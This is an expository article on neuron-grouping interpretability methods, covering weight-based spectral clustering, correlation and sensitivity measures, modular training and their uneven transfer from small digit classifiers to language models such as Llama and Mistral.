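# Transfer of neuron-grouping interpretability methods from small image networks to large language models

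## Neuron groups, digit classifiers and language models

Neuron grouping is an approach within interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Training adjusts the network's weights, which set how strongly one neuron affects another. A grouping method sorts the neurons into groups and treats each group as one unit when explaining the network. Researchers also call these neuron groups clusters, modules or communities.

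Researchers developed many of these methods on networks that recognise handwritten digits. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works, observes that researchers often test interpretability methods on small networks and simple tasks, and urges them to show that the methods scale. It gives the reason that a small network doing a simple task has few real-world uses, and that a model people can understand without special tools can sometimes replace it. Large language models have many uses and no such replacement. They also differ from digit classifiers in structure and size, so a method's success on digit classifiers is weak evidence that it will work on language models.

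### A network that classifies digits

MNIST is a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels and labelled from 0 to 9. The simplest network for the task is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, in which every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, trained 270 such networks, each with 784 inputs (one per pixel), two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and ten outputs.

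Each neuron in the first hidden layer takes the 784 pixel values $x_i$, multiplies each by its own weight, adds the products and a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero:

$h_j = \max(0, \sum_i w_{ij} x_i + b_j)$

The result is the neuron's activation. The cut at zero is a nonlinearity, and without one a stack of layers would collapse into a single weighted sum. The second hidden layer does the same with the 64 activations from the first. The output layer takes weighted sums once more, without the cut, and produces ten raw scores, the logits, one for each digit. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z_k$ into probabilities that add up to one:

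$p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_m e^{z_m}$

Suppose the logit for "3" is 5, the logit for "8" is 3 and the other eight logits are 0. Softmax gives "3" a probability of about 84%, "8" about 11%, and each remaining digit about 0.6%.

The whole network has 128 hidden neurons and about 55,000 weights. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, used somewhat larger digit classifiers, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 98% accuracy. Watanabe (2018), in *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, shrank the images to 14 by 14 pixels before training. All of these networks are small enough for one person to look at every neuron, given enough time.

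### A language model

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Most current models use a design called the transformer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains this design by following a running vector, called the residual stream, at each position in the text. The residual stream starts as a vector that the model looks up for the token at that position. Each later block reads from the stream and adds to it.

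The blocks come in pairs, and a pair makes up a layer. Attention comes first: at each position it decides which positions so far matter, gathers information from their residual streams and adds the result to the current one. The MLP block comes second and works on one position at a time. It resembles a digit classifier with a single hidden layer, except that it reads a residual stream instead of pixels and writes back to the residual stream instead of producing logits. In its simplest form it computes

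$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_u n_u w_u, \quad n_u = g(x \cdot v_u)$

where $v_u$ holds the input weights of neuron $u$, $g$ is a nonlinearity, $n_u$ is the activation and $w_u$ is the vector that the neuron writes. So each neuron checks the residual stream for one pattern and, to the degree that it finds the pattern, adds one fixed vector. Gaperon, a model built on Meta's Llama design, has 32 of these layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, according to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026).

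After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final residual stream into one logit for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Attention at each position covers only that position and earlier ones, so the prediction comes from the last position in the text, the only one with access to the whole input.

Because each block only adds its output to what came before, the logits are a sum with one term for each component, ignoring a rescaling step before each block. A single neuron therefore has its own direct term, which consists of one change to the logit of each token in the vocabulary. The neuron's full effect on the logits also includes the changes it causes through later layers.

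Ferrando and colleagues use the word "neuron" only for the values just after the nonlinearity, the $n_u$ above, because these are more likely to be individually meaningful. In a purely linear network, one could rotate a layer's activations and undo the rotation in the next set of weights without changing the outputs, so no single coordinate would mean anything in particular. A nonlinearity that acts on each value separately prevents this. Residual stream coordinates and attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) are not neurons in this sense. A neuron group in a transformer therefore covers only the MLP part of the computation, whereas in a digit MLP it could cover everything between the pixels and the logits.

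### Why anyone groups neurons

Researchers group the neurons in language models mostly because there are too many to examine one by one. The best-studied case is Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta, to which *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) applies a grouping method. Any six of the model's 32 layers hold 86,016 neurons, so the whole model has about 459,000. Nobody is going to read a description of every neuron, and a person who did would still not know how the neurons combine.

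Researchers hope that each group of neurons does one job. Filan and colleagues borrow the idea from engineering, where people understand a modular machine by inspecting each module and combining the explanations. Shilov and colleagues describe six neurons in Llama, each in a different layer, that raise the probability of words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Switching off any one of the six has almost no effect because the others compensate, so testing them one at a time would make each seem unimportant. Switching off several at once disrupts the prediction.

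Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated kinds of input, are hard to assign to a single group. Anthropic (2023) gives the example of a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features (properties of its input) than it has neurons, by spreading them over overlapping directions. If this is right, a method that puts each neuron in exactly one group misdescribes the network. However, Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread the classic evidence for superposition.

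These worries turned most research on language models away from neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that few of today's tools work on neurons. Many instead use the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to re-express the first one's activations as a long list of features, few of them active at once. Some recent work has returned to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, so an explanation in terms of neurons need not involve more parts. This move away from neurons and partial return helps explain why grouping methods for digit classifiers date from around 2018 to 2022 and a large grouping of a language model's neurons dates from 2026.

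### The four steps of a grouping method

However different they look on paper, grouping methods share a skeleton:

1. Choose a measure of how similar or how strongly connected two neurons are.
2. Compute it for the neurons in question and store the result as a table or a graph.
3. Divide the table or graph into groups.
4. Check the groups, by ablation or against a null model.

Lange and colleagues applied these steps at the smallest scale, in networks that classify digits. One of their measures of similarity is the covariance of two neurons' activations over a set of test images, or how much the two rise and fall together. For a hidden layer of 64 neurons, this gives a 64-by-64 table. An algorithm then looks for the division that puts similar neurons together more often than chance would, and it rarely uses more than six groups. For comparison, they ran the same analysis on 500 untrained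 networks.

The comparison matters because a clustering algorithm returns groups for any input. A null model shows how good the groups look without learned structure. Filan and colleagues build theirs by shuffling the weights within each layer of the trained network. Shuffling changes only the weights' positions, so any advantage of the original network must come from how its weights are arranged. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, leave the network unchanged and compare each group with 19 random sets of the same number of neurons from the same layer.

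Ablation means switching off a neuron or a group, usually by setting its activation to zero, and seeing what changes. In a transformer, this removes the neuron's term from the sum that the MLP block adds to the residual stream, which changes the input to every later block. Ablation is a stronger check than correlation because it shows that the network uses the group. But the effect of removing one neuron depends on which others have been removed, as Räuker and colleagues warn and as happens with the "an" neurons.

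Shilov and colleagues test whether a group of neurons is necessary and sufficient for a prediction. A group is necessary if switching it off changes the prediction substantially, and sufficient if the prediction survives when the other neurons in the same layers are switched off instead. They measure the change by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Switching off the six "an" neurons gives a median divergence of 4.99 on prompts ending in "an", while switching off six random neurons leaves most predictions nearly unchanged. When the only neurons left on in their layers are those six and four that matter for a large share of all text, the median is 0.053. That low figure would mean little if the six layers contributed nothing to the prediction, so the test also requires that switching off all the neurons in those layers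 changes the prediction substantially. Doing so gives a median divergence of 3.15.

| Work | Network | Measure | Division | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watanabe | Digit MLP | Each neuron's correlations with every input and output | Hierarchical clustering, which merges the most similar groups step by step | Reading each group's average correlations |
| Filan and colleagues | Digit MLPs and other image networks | Size of the weight between two neurons | Spectral clustering, which looks for cuts through weak connections | Shuffled weights |
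| Hod and colleagues | Image classifiers | Size of the weight, or correlation of activations | Spectral clustering | Ablation and other tests, against random groups |
| Lange and colleagues | Digit MLPs | Eight measures of similar response or similar effect | Search for the highest modularity score | Untrained networks |
| Shilov and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | How often two neurons matter for the same prediction | Leiden community detection, which looks for densely linked sets | Ablation on new prompts, against a random baseline |

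The methods differ most in the last column. Watanabe's groups have readable summaries, for example that a group is associated with dark pixels in the shape of a 6 and with the output for "6". They have no statistical test, which Watanabe lists as future work.

None of the four steps requires anyone to state what a group does, so a group can beat every null model and still have no description. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) divide reverse engineering a network into breaking it into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. Grouping neurons is one way to do the first.

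### What "it transfers" can mean

Someone who reports that a grouping method transfers from digit classifiers to language models may be making any of four claims:

1. The procedure runs on the larger model.
2. It finds more structure there than in a null model.
3. The groups that it finds do identifiable jobs.
4. The groups explain a useful share of the model's behaviour.

Watanabe expected clustering by correlations to work on any network whose units give a value for each input. In a larger and deeper network, however, a group may contain neurons from distant layers, and the result gets harder to draw. The method could therefore run to completion without producing anything a person can use.

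Whether neuron groups beat a null model depends on the statistic used. In Hod and colleagues' image networks, the groups were important (accuracy fell when they were ablated) disproportionately often compared with random groups, but they were not always more important on average. Both can be true if some groups are much more important than random ones and others are less important. A report that a language model's groups "beat random" therefore needs to include the statistic used.

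Showing that a group does an identifiable job requires naming the job and then testing whether the name fits. Shilov and colleagues did both for the "an" group. Of the 20,339 prompts on which the full group passed their ablation tests, 99.7% ended in the article "an". They then drew 8,000 prompts ending in "an", regardless of whether the group had passed on them, and found that the group mattered for most. Few groups in any network have been studied this closely. Räuker and colleagues judged in 2022 that methods which partition a network had had "very limited success" at finding divisions into many distinct parts, so even the results from small networks are not a high standard to meet for this claim.

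A method can find thousands of real groups that together account for little of what the model does. Shilov and colleagues' groups account for at least one layer's contribution to the prediction on 10.3% of new prompts, against 3% for a random baseline. One layer's contribution is well short of the whole prediction. This coverage may be enough for a researcher who wants to know how a model handles "an", but it is far too little for anyone who wants to rule out that the model does something harmful.

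## Grouping neurons by the weights between them

The weight between two neurons is the most direct measure of how strongly they interact, and researchers can use it to group neurons without running the network on any images. Filan and colleagues built their method on this measure. They hypothesized that if parts of a network compute different things independently, the neurons within each part will have strong weights between them and weak weights to the rest of the network.

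### From a weight graph to groups

Filan and colleagues turn a digit classifier into a graph whose nodes are its pixels, neurons and logits. Edges connect nodes in adjacent layers, and each edge's weight is the absolute value of the network's weight between those nodes. This discards the sign, so a neuron that strongly excites another counts the same as one that strongly suppresses it. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, each node is a channel (all the outputs of one filter), and the edge weight is the sum of the absolute values of the filter weights that link two channels.

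The n-cut scores a division of this graph into $k$ groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$:

$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X_i})}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$

Here $W(X_i, \bar{X_i})$ is the total weight of the edges that leave group $i$. The volume $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the total weight of the edges at each node, added up over the nodes in the group, so an edge inside the group counts twice, once for each end.

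Take two triangles whose internal edges have weight 1, joined by a single edge of weight 0.2. Each triangle has a volume of 3 × 2 + 0.2 = 6.2, and the weight leaving it is 0.2. Dividing the graph into the two triangles therefore gives an n-cut of 2 × 0.2/6.2 ≈ 0.065. Splitting off one corner that does not touch the joining edge is much worse. Both of the corner's edges leave its group, which contributes 2/2 = 1, and the other five nodes contribute 2/10.4 ≈ 0.19, for a total of about 1.19. (A layered network contains no triangles, since edges run only between adjacent layers, but the arithmetic is the same.)

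If we pick a group at random and then pick one of its edge ends with probability proportional to edge weight, the chance that the edge leaves the group is the n-cut divided by $k$. For the triangles, this chance is about 3%. Twelve random groups of equal volume would keep about a twelfth of their edge weight inside, so their n-cut would be about 11.

Nobody can try every division of a large graph, and finding the one with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently. Spectral clustering solves an easier version of the problem, in which each node gets a few real numbers instead of a group label:

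1. Put the edge weights in a matrix $A$ and each node's total edge weight on the diagonal of a matrix $D$. Compute $L_{\text{norm}} = D^{-1}(D - A)$.
2. Find the $k$ eigenvectors of $L_{\text{norm}}$ with the smallest eigenvalues. (An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor.) Each one assigns a number to every node, and a small eigenvalue means that strongly linked nodes get similar numbers.
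3. Treat each node's $k$ numbers as coordinates and run k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into $k$ groups around $k$ centres.

For the two triangles, the first eigenvector gives every node the same value, so it can't help separate them. The second, with an eigenvalue of about 0.06, gives the nodes of one triangle 1, 1 and 0.88, and those of the other −0.88, −1 and −1. The two nodes on the joining edge have the values slightly closer to zero. K-means can then easily separate the triangles.

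The researcher has to choose $k$, the number of groups. Filan and colleagues used 12 and got similar results with 4, 7 and 10. With $k = 2$, none of 40 pruned networks was more separable than its shuffled copies, so the findings below do not hold for every $k$.

### How separable trained image networks are

Filan and colleagues shuffle each trained network's weights 50 times, regroup the neurons each time, and compare the resulting n-cuts with the original network's. If the arrangement of the weights made no difference, the trained network would have a lower n-cut than all 50 shuffled copies about one time in 51. A later section compares other null models.

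In the main experiments, MLPs trained for 20 passes through the data and then for 20 more while a pruning procedure deleted weights until 90% of them were gone. The reason for pruning came from biology, where pressure to keep connections few may produce modular structure. Some networks also trained with dropout, which switches off a random half of the neurons at each training step, or with an L1 or L2 penalty, both of which discourage large weights. On MNIST, all the variants were about equally accurate, with these averages over five networks each:

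| Training | Pruned | n-cut | n-cut of shuffles | Edge weight leaving a group | Networks below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | 10.02 | 10.17 | 84% | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | No | 9.97 | 10.30 | 83% | 5 of 5 |
| L1 penalty | No | 9.06 | 6.50 | 76% | 0 of 5 |
| L2 penalty | No | 9.64 | 9.39 | 80% | 1 of 5 |
| Plain | Yes | 8.88 | 9.18 | 74% | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | Yes | 8.35 | 9.25 | 70% | 5 of 5 |
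| L1 penalty | Yes | 10.06 | 2.72 | 84% | 0 of 5 |
| L2 penalty | Yes | 8.34 | 8.60 | 69% | 3 of 5 |

Before training, the same networks have n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4. Pruning lowers the n-cut substantially, but lowers that of the shuffles almost as much, so most of the drop comes from having fewer weights rather than from their arrangement. Dropout affects the arrangement more, tripling the gap between trained, pruned networks and their shuffles from about 0.3 to 0.9. This was surprising because an earlier version of the paper, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), had suggested that dropout might make networks less separable by encouraging each neuron to spread its weights over many inputs, since any of them may be dropped.

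Both the positions of the surviving weights and their sizes contribute to the gap in n-cut between trained and fully shuffled networks. When Filan and colleagues shuffled only the non-zero weights and left the deleted ones in place, the resulting networks had lower n-cuts than fully shuffled ones, but the trained networks they examined had even lower n-cuts.

In the L1 rows, the shuffled networks look far more separable than the trained ones, perhaps because a very sparse graph breaks into fragments when its edges are scattered at random. With the L2 penalty, some trained networks had n-cuts near zero because a few neurons had almost no links to the rest. Filan and colleagues reasonably discarded those runs and retrained, but readers need to check the group sizes before treating a low n-cut as evidence of structure.

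Even in the best cases, about 70% of the edge weight at a group's neurons is on connections to other groups, so the groups are far from separate enough to study in isolation. The 2020 version, which used four groups, described its trained networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

Other image networks gave mixed results. MLPs trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images in the same format as MNIST, behaved like those in the table, but small convolutional networks did not. None of the 40 pruned ones that Filan and colleagues trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST scored below all its shuffles, although all ten unpruned ones with an L2 penalty did. A larger convolutional network of the VGG design, trained on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, was reliably more separable than its shuffles only with both dropout and pruning. Since pruning is not standard practice, this is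 weak support for expecting separable wiring in the networks people use.

The evidence is stronger from six large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs. All six had lower n-cuts than at least 99 of 100 shuffles, but the differences were small. ResNet-50 scored 4.125 and its shuffles averaged 4.185, a difference of only 1.4%. That is still about 60 standard deviations, because shuffles of such a large network hardly vary. In a network the size of a language model, almost any departure from randomness would pass this test, so the size of the difference matters more than its statistical significance. Filan and colleagues tested no language models and left open whether their results extend beyond image classification.

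### Separable wiring and what groups do

The method doesn't show what any group does, but one experiment suggests a link between wiring and function. Filan and colleagues squeezed two digits side by side into each image. In one version, the digits were the same and the network had to name them. In the other, they differed and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, a task that favors processing the two halves separately. After pruning, the networks that added had an average n-cut of 8.46, against 9.18 for their shuffles. The networks that named a repeated digit had 8.92, against 9.04. The task with independent parts therefore produced more separable wiring, which is consistent with the hypothesis.

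Networks can also develop separable wiring when their training data has no structure. Filan and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels. The networks learned nothing, and after pruning they were no more separable than their shuffles. With only 3,000 such images and more training, all ten networks without dropout memorised every label and were more separable than their shuffles by 8.75 to 9.15, a slightly larger gap than for plain pruned networks on MNIST. Separable wiring therefore comes with learning and is not a by-product of the training algorithm. But memorised noise contains no strokes or loops for groups of neurons to specialise in, so a low n-cut does not show that the groups correspond to anything a person would recognise.

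A low n-cut is also easy to produce. Before training, Filan and colleagues randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags, then weakened the weights between neurons with different tags and strengthened those between neurons with the same tag. Much of this separation remained after ordinary training and pruning on MNIST. The n-cut was 5.75, compared with 9.20 for the shuffles, with no loss of accuracy.

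In his dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) treats function as a separate question that needs its own tests, and he uses those of Hod and colleagues. He concludes that clustering finds groups that matter and respond consistently to features of the input, "although not all groups of neurons found are so".

### Training networks to come apart

If the groups in ordinary networks are too entangled to study separately, researchers can instead train networks whose groups are easier to separate. Golechha, Cope and Schoots took this approach with image classifiers in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (2024), and Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues extended it to language models in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (2025).

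They work on one weight matrix at a time and divide both its inputs and its outputs into $k$ groups, so that each input group has a matching output group. Their measure of separation, in the 2025 paper, is the share of squared weight that stays within matching groups:

$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2 \, [i \text{ and } j \text{ in matching groups}]}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$

A value of 1 means complete separation, and random groups of equal size give about $1/k$. The 2024 formula used the weights without squaring them, so positive and negative weights could cancel. Squaring prevents this and gives large weights more influence.

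Ordinary networks score poorly. A version of spectral clustering adapted to single weight matrices reached only about 0.6 on a CIFAR-10 network with two groups, where chance gives 0.5. On Pythia-70m, a small language model, Golechha and colleagues also found 0.60 with two groups, but 0.24 with four and 0.12 with eight, both slightly below chance. This is one of the few direct attempts to apply weight-based clustering to a language model. The method may score poorly there partly because it treats each weight matrix alone, whereas an MLP block in a transformer is also connected to distant layers through the residual stream, as a later section explains.

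To separate the groups, Golechha and colleagues add a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} - \lambda C$

The first part, cross-entropy, penalises wrong predictions, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, rewards separation. In the 2024 paper, the network trained briefly, spectral clustering produced the groups, and training continued with the extra term. By 2025 the researchers had dropped the clustering step, because a better starting division made no lasting difference. They instead cut each layer into equal blocks and let training determine what each block did. The method now imposes groups chosen beforehand rather than discovering groups in a network.

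The MNIST network was an MLP with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, divided into four groups. It reached a separation of 0.99 and performed about as well as an ordinary network. Golechha and colleagues then extracted a circuit for each digit, which is the set of connections left after an automated procedure removed every one the network could do without. The ordinary network's circuits had 8% to 68% more parameters than the separated network's, depending on the digit, and about 38% more on average.

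On CIFAR-10 the difference was larger, with circuits in the ordinary network averaging 61% more parameters. Golechha and colleagues also switched groups on and off, and found that the separated network could recognise deer with only one particular group on, but not with that group off. Another group was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks.

A single-layer transformer learned modular addition, in which it adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. It solved the task completely with all of its components fully separated, which made the network simpler to search. Its internal representation of the numbers closely resembled the one that earlier researchers had found in an ordinary transformer trained on the same task, which suggests that it had learned the same algorithm.

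Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned existing language models instead of training new ones from scratch. With four groups, two passes through the fine-tuning data raised Pythia-70m's separation from 0.24 to 0.97. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, they used Wikipedia text to separate the input matrices of the MLP blocks into four groups, then tested each group with the other three switched off. About 30% of the predictions tested needed more than one group in an ordinary fine-tuned copy, compared with about 1% in the separated copy.

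This result may reflect redundancy rather than specialisation. According to the paper's explanation of its counts, in many cases three of the four groups could each make the right prediction alone. Some of these predictions may hardly need the MLP neurons at all, since attention was still running. The findings also describe a modified copy of GPT-2, so using them to understand the original would require showing that the copy works the same way.

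The 2024 paper and the first 2025 version both present specialisation as a benefit of the training, with groups that specialise in particular labels. But a later version, which Golechha and colleagues retitled *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity*, finds that separated models show no more task specialisation than ordinary ones. It keeps the finding of smaller circuits. The deer and truck results came from the separated network alone, so they could not show that training for separation had caused the specialisation. The later version adds tests on chemistry questions, with a model trained without separation as a control.

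Theory also gives a reason to expect that separating neurons into blocks will reduce performance in larger models. Under superposition, the number of features a layer can hold grows exponentially with its width, so four separate blocks of 16 neurons can hold far fewer features than one block of 64. Golechha and colleagues present this as an advantage because it leaves less to search, but a language model may need the extra capacity. The 2024 paper predicted that the trade-off between separation and performance would become harder for larger models and more difficult tasks.

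### Grouping neurons that read the same input

Another method groups neurons by the similarity of their input weights rather than by the connections between layers. Two neurons in the same MLP block have no weight between them, but if their input weights are similar, they respond to similar patterns in the residual stream and should tend to be active together. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MoEfication*, grouped neurons this way to make language models faster. The name comes from "mixture of experts", a design in which a small router picks a few sub-networks, called experts, for each input and skips the rest.

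The method relies on most neurons being inactive most of the time. In T5-Large, a language model with 700 million parameters, 90% of inputs activated fewer than 5% of the neurons. Zhang and colleagues treated each neuron's input weights as a point in space and grouped the points using balanced k-means, which makes all the groups the same size, in this case 32 neurons. Equal sizes suit parallel hardware, but there is no reason to think that a network's natural groups, if it has any, are equally large.

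T5-Large kept nearly all its accuracy when a trained router chose 20% of the neurons for each input. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 87.5%, compared with 89.5% for the full model. An arbitrary split that ignored the weights scored 84.1%. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained router with one that used the neurons' actual activations, the arbitrary split reached 87.3% and the weight-based groups 88.8%. Most of the saving in computation therefore comes from so few neurons being active, and the grouping adds a modest amount. The paper presents its results as confirmation that these blocks contain functional partitions, which is hard to reconcile with how well arbitrary groups do.

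The method has to change for many recent models because their MLP blocks are gated. Each neuron in a gated block has two sets of input weights and multiplies the two results, so one set, the gate, largely determines whether the neuron is active. *Exploiting Activation Sparsity with Dense to Dynamic-k Mixture-of-Experts Conversion* (2023) therefore clusters the gate weights.

Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, used the same clustering for interpretability. They divided each MLP block into 96 groups in ViT, a transformer that classifies images, and into 128 groups in Mistral 7B, a language model. Mistral's blocks are gated, so each has two sets of input weights. The paper mentions only "input weights", so it is unclear which set they clustered.

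The researchers also looked for neurons that matter for a particular kind of input, such as medical papers or computer code. They scored each neuron by how active it was on that input compared with a broad mixture of inputs, then switched off the top scorers until accuracy on the chosen input had dropped by a set amount. In Mistral, reaching the target drop of 20% meant switching off about 3.4% of the neurons on average. The side effects often made sense. For example, removing the neurons for PubMed Central, an archive of medical papers, also hurt Mistral's answers to questions on anatomy, genetics and clinical knowledge. But removing the neurons for legal texts had little effect on questions about professional law, and removing those for code raised the score on abstract algebra to 118% of its original value.

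Pochinkov and colleagues then repeated the selection in a single untrained copy of each model, with random weights. The overlaps between the neurons chosen for different kinds of input followed a similar pattern to that in the trained models. Two collections of medical text, for example, shared many of their top neurons even in the untrained Mistral. Training changed the size of the overlaps considerably, mostly by reducing large ones between unrelated subjects. The researchers take the similarity as support for a weak form of the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a random network already contains a useful sub-network that training brings out. A simpler explanation is that similar texts contain similar words, and similar inputs activate the same neurons whatever the weights are. Either way, an overlap between two tasks' neurons is not evidence of learned structure until it has been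 compared with the overlap in an untrained model.

Finally, they checked whether the neurons for one kind of input were concentrated in a few of the weight-based groups or spread evenly across all of them. In both models, these neurons were more concentrated after training than before, so the groups do reflect something learned in training. The match between these neurons and the groups was strongest in the early layers of ViT and in the early and late layers of Mistral. In Mistral's middle layers, neurons with similar input weights were less likely to matter for the same subject. Pochinkov and colleagues ablated only neurons selected by activity, not the weight-based groups, so their results cannot show that Mistral depends on any of those groups.

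## Grouping neurons by what they respond to and what they change

Two neurons with a strong weight between them may do quite different things, so researchers interested in function often run the network on test images and group the neurons that behave alike. Behaving alike can mean responding to the same inputs or changing the outputs in the same way. In digit classifiers, these two definitions produce different groups.

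### A correlation profile for each neuron

Watanabe describes each hidden neuron by its correlation with every pixel and every output. For pixel $i$ and neuron $k$, the correlation is

$v_{ik} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(x_i, h_k)}{\mathrm{sd}(x_i)\,\mathrm{sd}(h_k)}$

where $\mathrm{cov}$ is the covariance over a set of images and $\mathrm{sd}$ is the standard deviation. The value is 1 if the pixel and the neuron rise and fall in perfect step, −1 if one rises exactly as the other falls, and 0 if they have no linear relation. The same formula applies to the outputs. With images of 14 by 14 pixels and ten outputs, each neuron gets a profile of 206 numbers.

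Watanabe's earlier methods recorded only the strength of each relation, so they could not distinguish a neuron that responds to ink in some region from one that responds to blank paper there. Correlations can distinguish them because they also record the sign. But Watanabe treats two neurons with exactly opposite profiles as having the same role, so the method aligns the signs of the profiles before grouping the neurons. The algorithm picks a neuron at random, adds up the similarity of its profile to all the others, and flips the profile if the total is negative. It repeats this 5,000 times.

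Flipping makes sense for this network because its neurons use the sigmoid function, $s(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, for which $s(-z) = 1 - s(z)$. A neuron and its opposite therefore carry the same information, and the next layer can use either one by reversing a weight and adjusting a constant. Flipping is harder to justify for neurons that replace negative values with zero, because they discard differences between negative values that their opposites preserve.

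Watanabe then groups the profiles by Ward's method. Each neuron starts in a group of its own, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger least increases the total squared distance between the profiles and their group averages. Merging groups $A$ and $B$ increases it by

$\Delta = \frac{|A||B|}{|A|+|B|} \, \lVert \bar{v}_A - \bar{v}_B \rVert^2$

where $|A|$ is the number of neurons in $A$ and $\bar{v}_A$ is their average profile. Merging two single neurons at a distance of 1 costs 0.5, while merging two groups of ten at the same distance costs 5, so large groups merge late unless they are very similar. The result is a tree that a reader can cut at any number of groups, and the average profile serves as a summary of each group.

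On MNIST, Watanabe cuts the tree into 4, 8 and 16 groups. With four groups, one correlates with the shape of a 6 and negatively with the output for "7". Another responds to ink on the left of the image, and correlates positively with the outputs for "0", "4" and "6" and negatively with those for "3" and "7". A third correlates with a 0-shaped region and the output for "0". The fourth has a less clear pattern. It correlates negatively with a region shaped like a 9, and positively with the rest of the image and the outputs for "2" and "6".

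The finer groups are not always easier to name. One part of the untidy group uses the 9-shaped region but correlates mainly with the output "2". When that part is split again, one piece is almost identical to the part before the split, and the other has no output correlation, positive or negative, larger than 0.2.

The profiles also contain less information about outputs than they seem to. Of the 206 numbers, 196 concern pixels, so the inputs will dominate the distances unless the output correlations are much larger. Although Watanabe calls the output correlations effects, a neuron can correlate with an output without affecting it. For example, a neuron that responds to sixes but has outgoing weights of zero would still correlate with the output "6", because other neurons raise that output on the same images.

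In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Watanabe trained a network to predict the prices of taro, radish and carrot from the previous 36 months. The three main groups of neurons had similar correlations with the outputs but relied on different months. One used prices from 1, 12, 24 and 36 months earlier, another used prices from 8, 20 and 32 months earlier, and the third used nearly all months about equally. Grouping the neurons by the outputs alone would probably have merged all three.

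### Response and effect give different groups

Lange and colleagues kept the two kinds of similarity apart and compared the resulting groups. They call a measure upstream if it concerns how the inputs drive a neuron, and downstream if it concerns how the neuron drives the outputs. They used two of each:

| Measure | Kind | Two neurons are similar if |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | Upstream | their activations rise and fall together across images |
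| Input sensitivity | Upstream | small changes to the same pixels change both activations |
| Output sensitivity | Downstream | small changes to their activations change the same logits |
| Loss Hessian | Downstream | the effect of one on the loss depends on the activation of the other |

Each measure has a raw version and a version that corrects for how strongly each neuron varies, making eight versions in all. All eight use absolute values, so two neurons that do opposite things count as similar.

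Output sensitivity between neurons $i$ and $j$ is

$S_{ij} = \left| \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k} \sum_{m} \frac{\partial z_m}{\partial h_i} \frac{\partial z_m}{\partial h_j} \right|$

where $z_m$ is the logit for digit $m$ and the outer sum runs over the $K$ test images. In the last hidden layer, each derivative is just the weight from the neuron to the logit. The measure therefore groups neurons that raise and lower the same digits.

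To turn a table of similarities into groups, Lange and colleagues maximise the modularity score. They scale the table so that its entries add up to one, and compute

$Q = \sum_{i,j \text{ in the same group}} (\tilde{A}_{ij} - a_i a_j)$

where $\tilde{A}_{ij}$ is the scaled similarity of neurons $i$ and $j$, and $a_i$ is the sum of neuron $i$'s row. The product $a_i a_j$ is the similarity to expect if the neurons kept their totals but paired up at random. For the two triangles in the previous section, joined by an edge of weight 0.2, the natural division gives $12/12.4 - 0.5 \approx 0.47$. Putting all six nodes in one group gives zero. Unlike spectral clustering with the n-cut, this method needs no choice of the number of groups, because the best division determines it.

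Lange and colleagues kept the 249 of 270 trained networks that reached at least 80% accuracy. The upstream measures mostly gave similar groups, as did the downstream measures, but the upstream groups had little in common with the downstream ones. The same division appeared in wider networks, with 256 neurons per layer, and in deeper ones, with five hidden layers. The researchers had predicted that all eight measures would give broadly consistent groups.

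For example, one neuron might respond to sevens with a crossbar and another to sevens without. An upstream measure separates them because they are rarely active on the same image. A downstream measure groups them together because both raise the logit for "7". Both groupings are valid, so a claim to have found "the groups" in a network is incomplete without the measure used to find them. A researcher who groups neurons by their responses still has to test separately how they affect the output.

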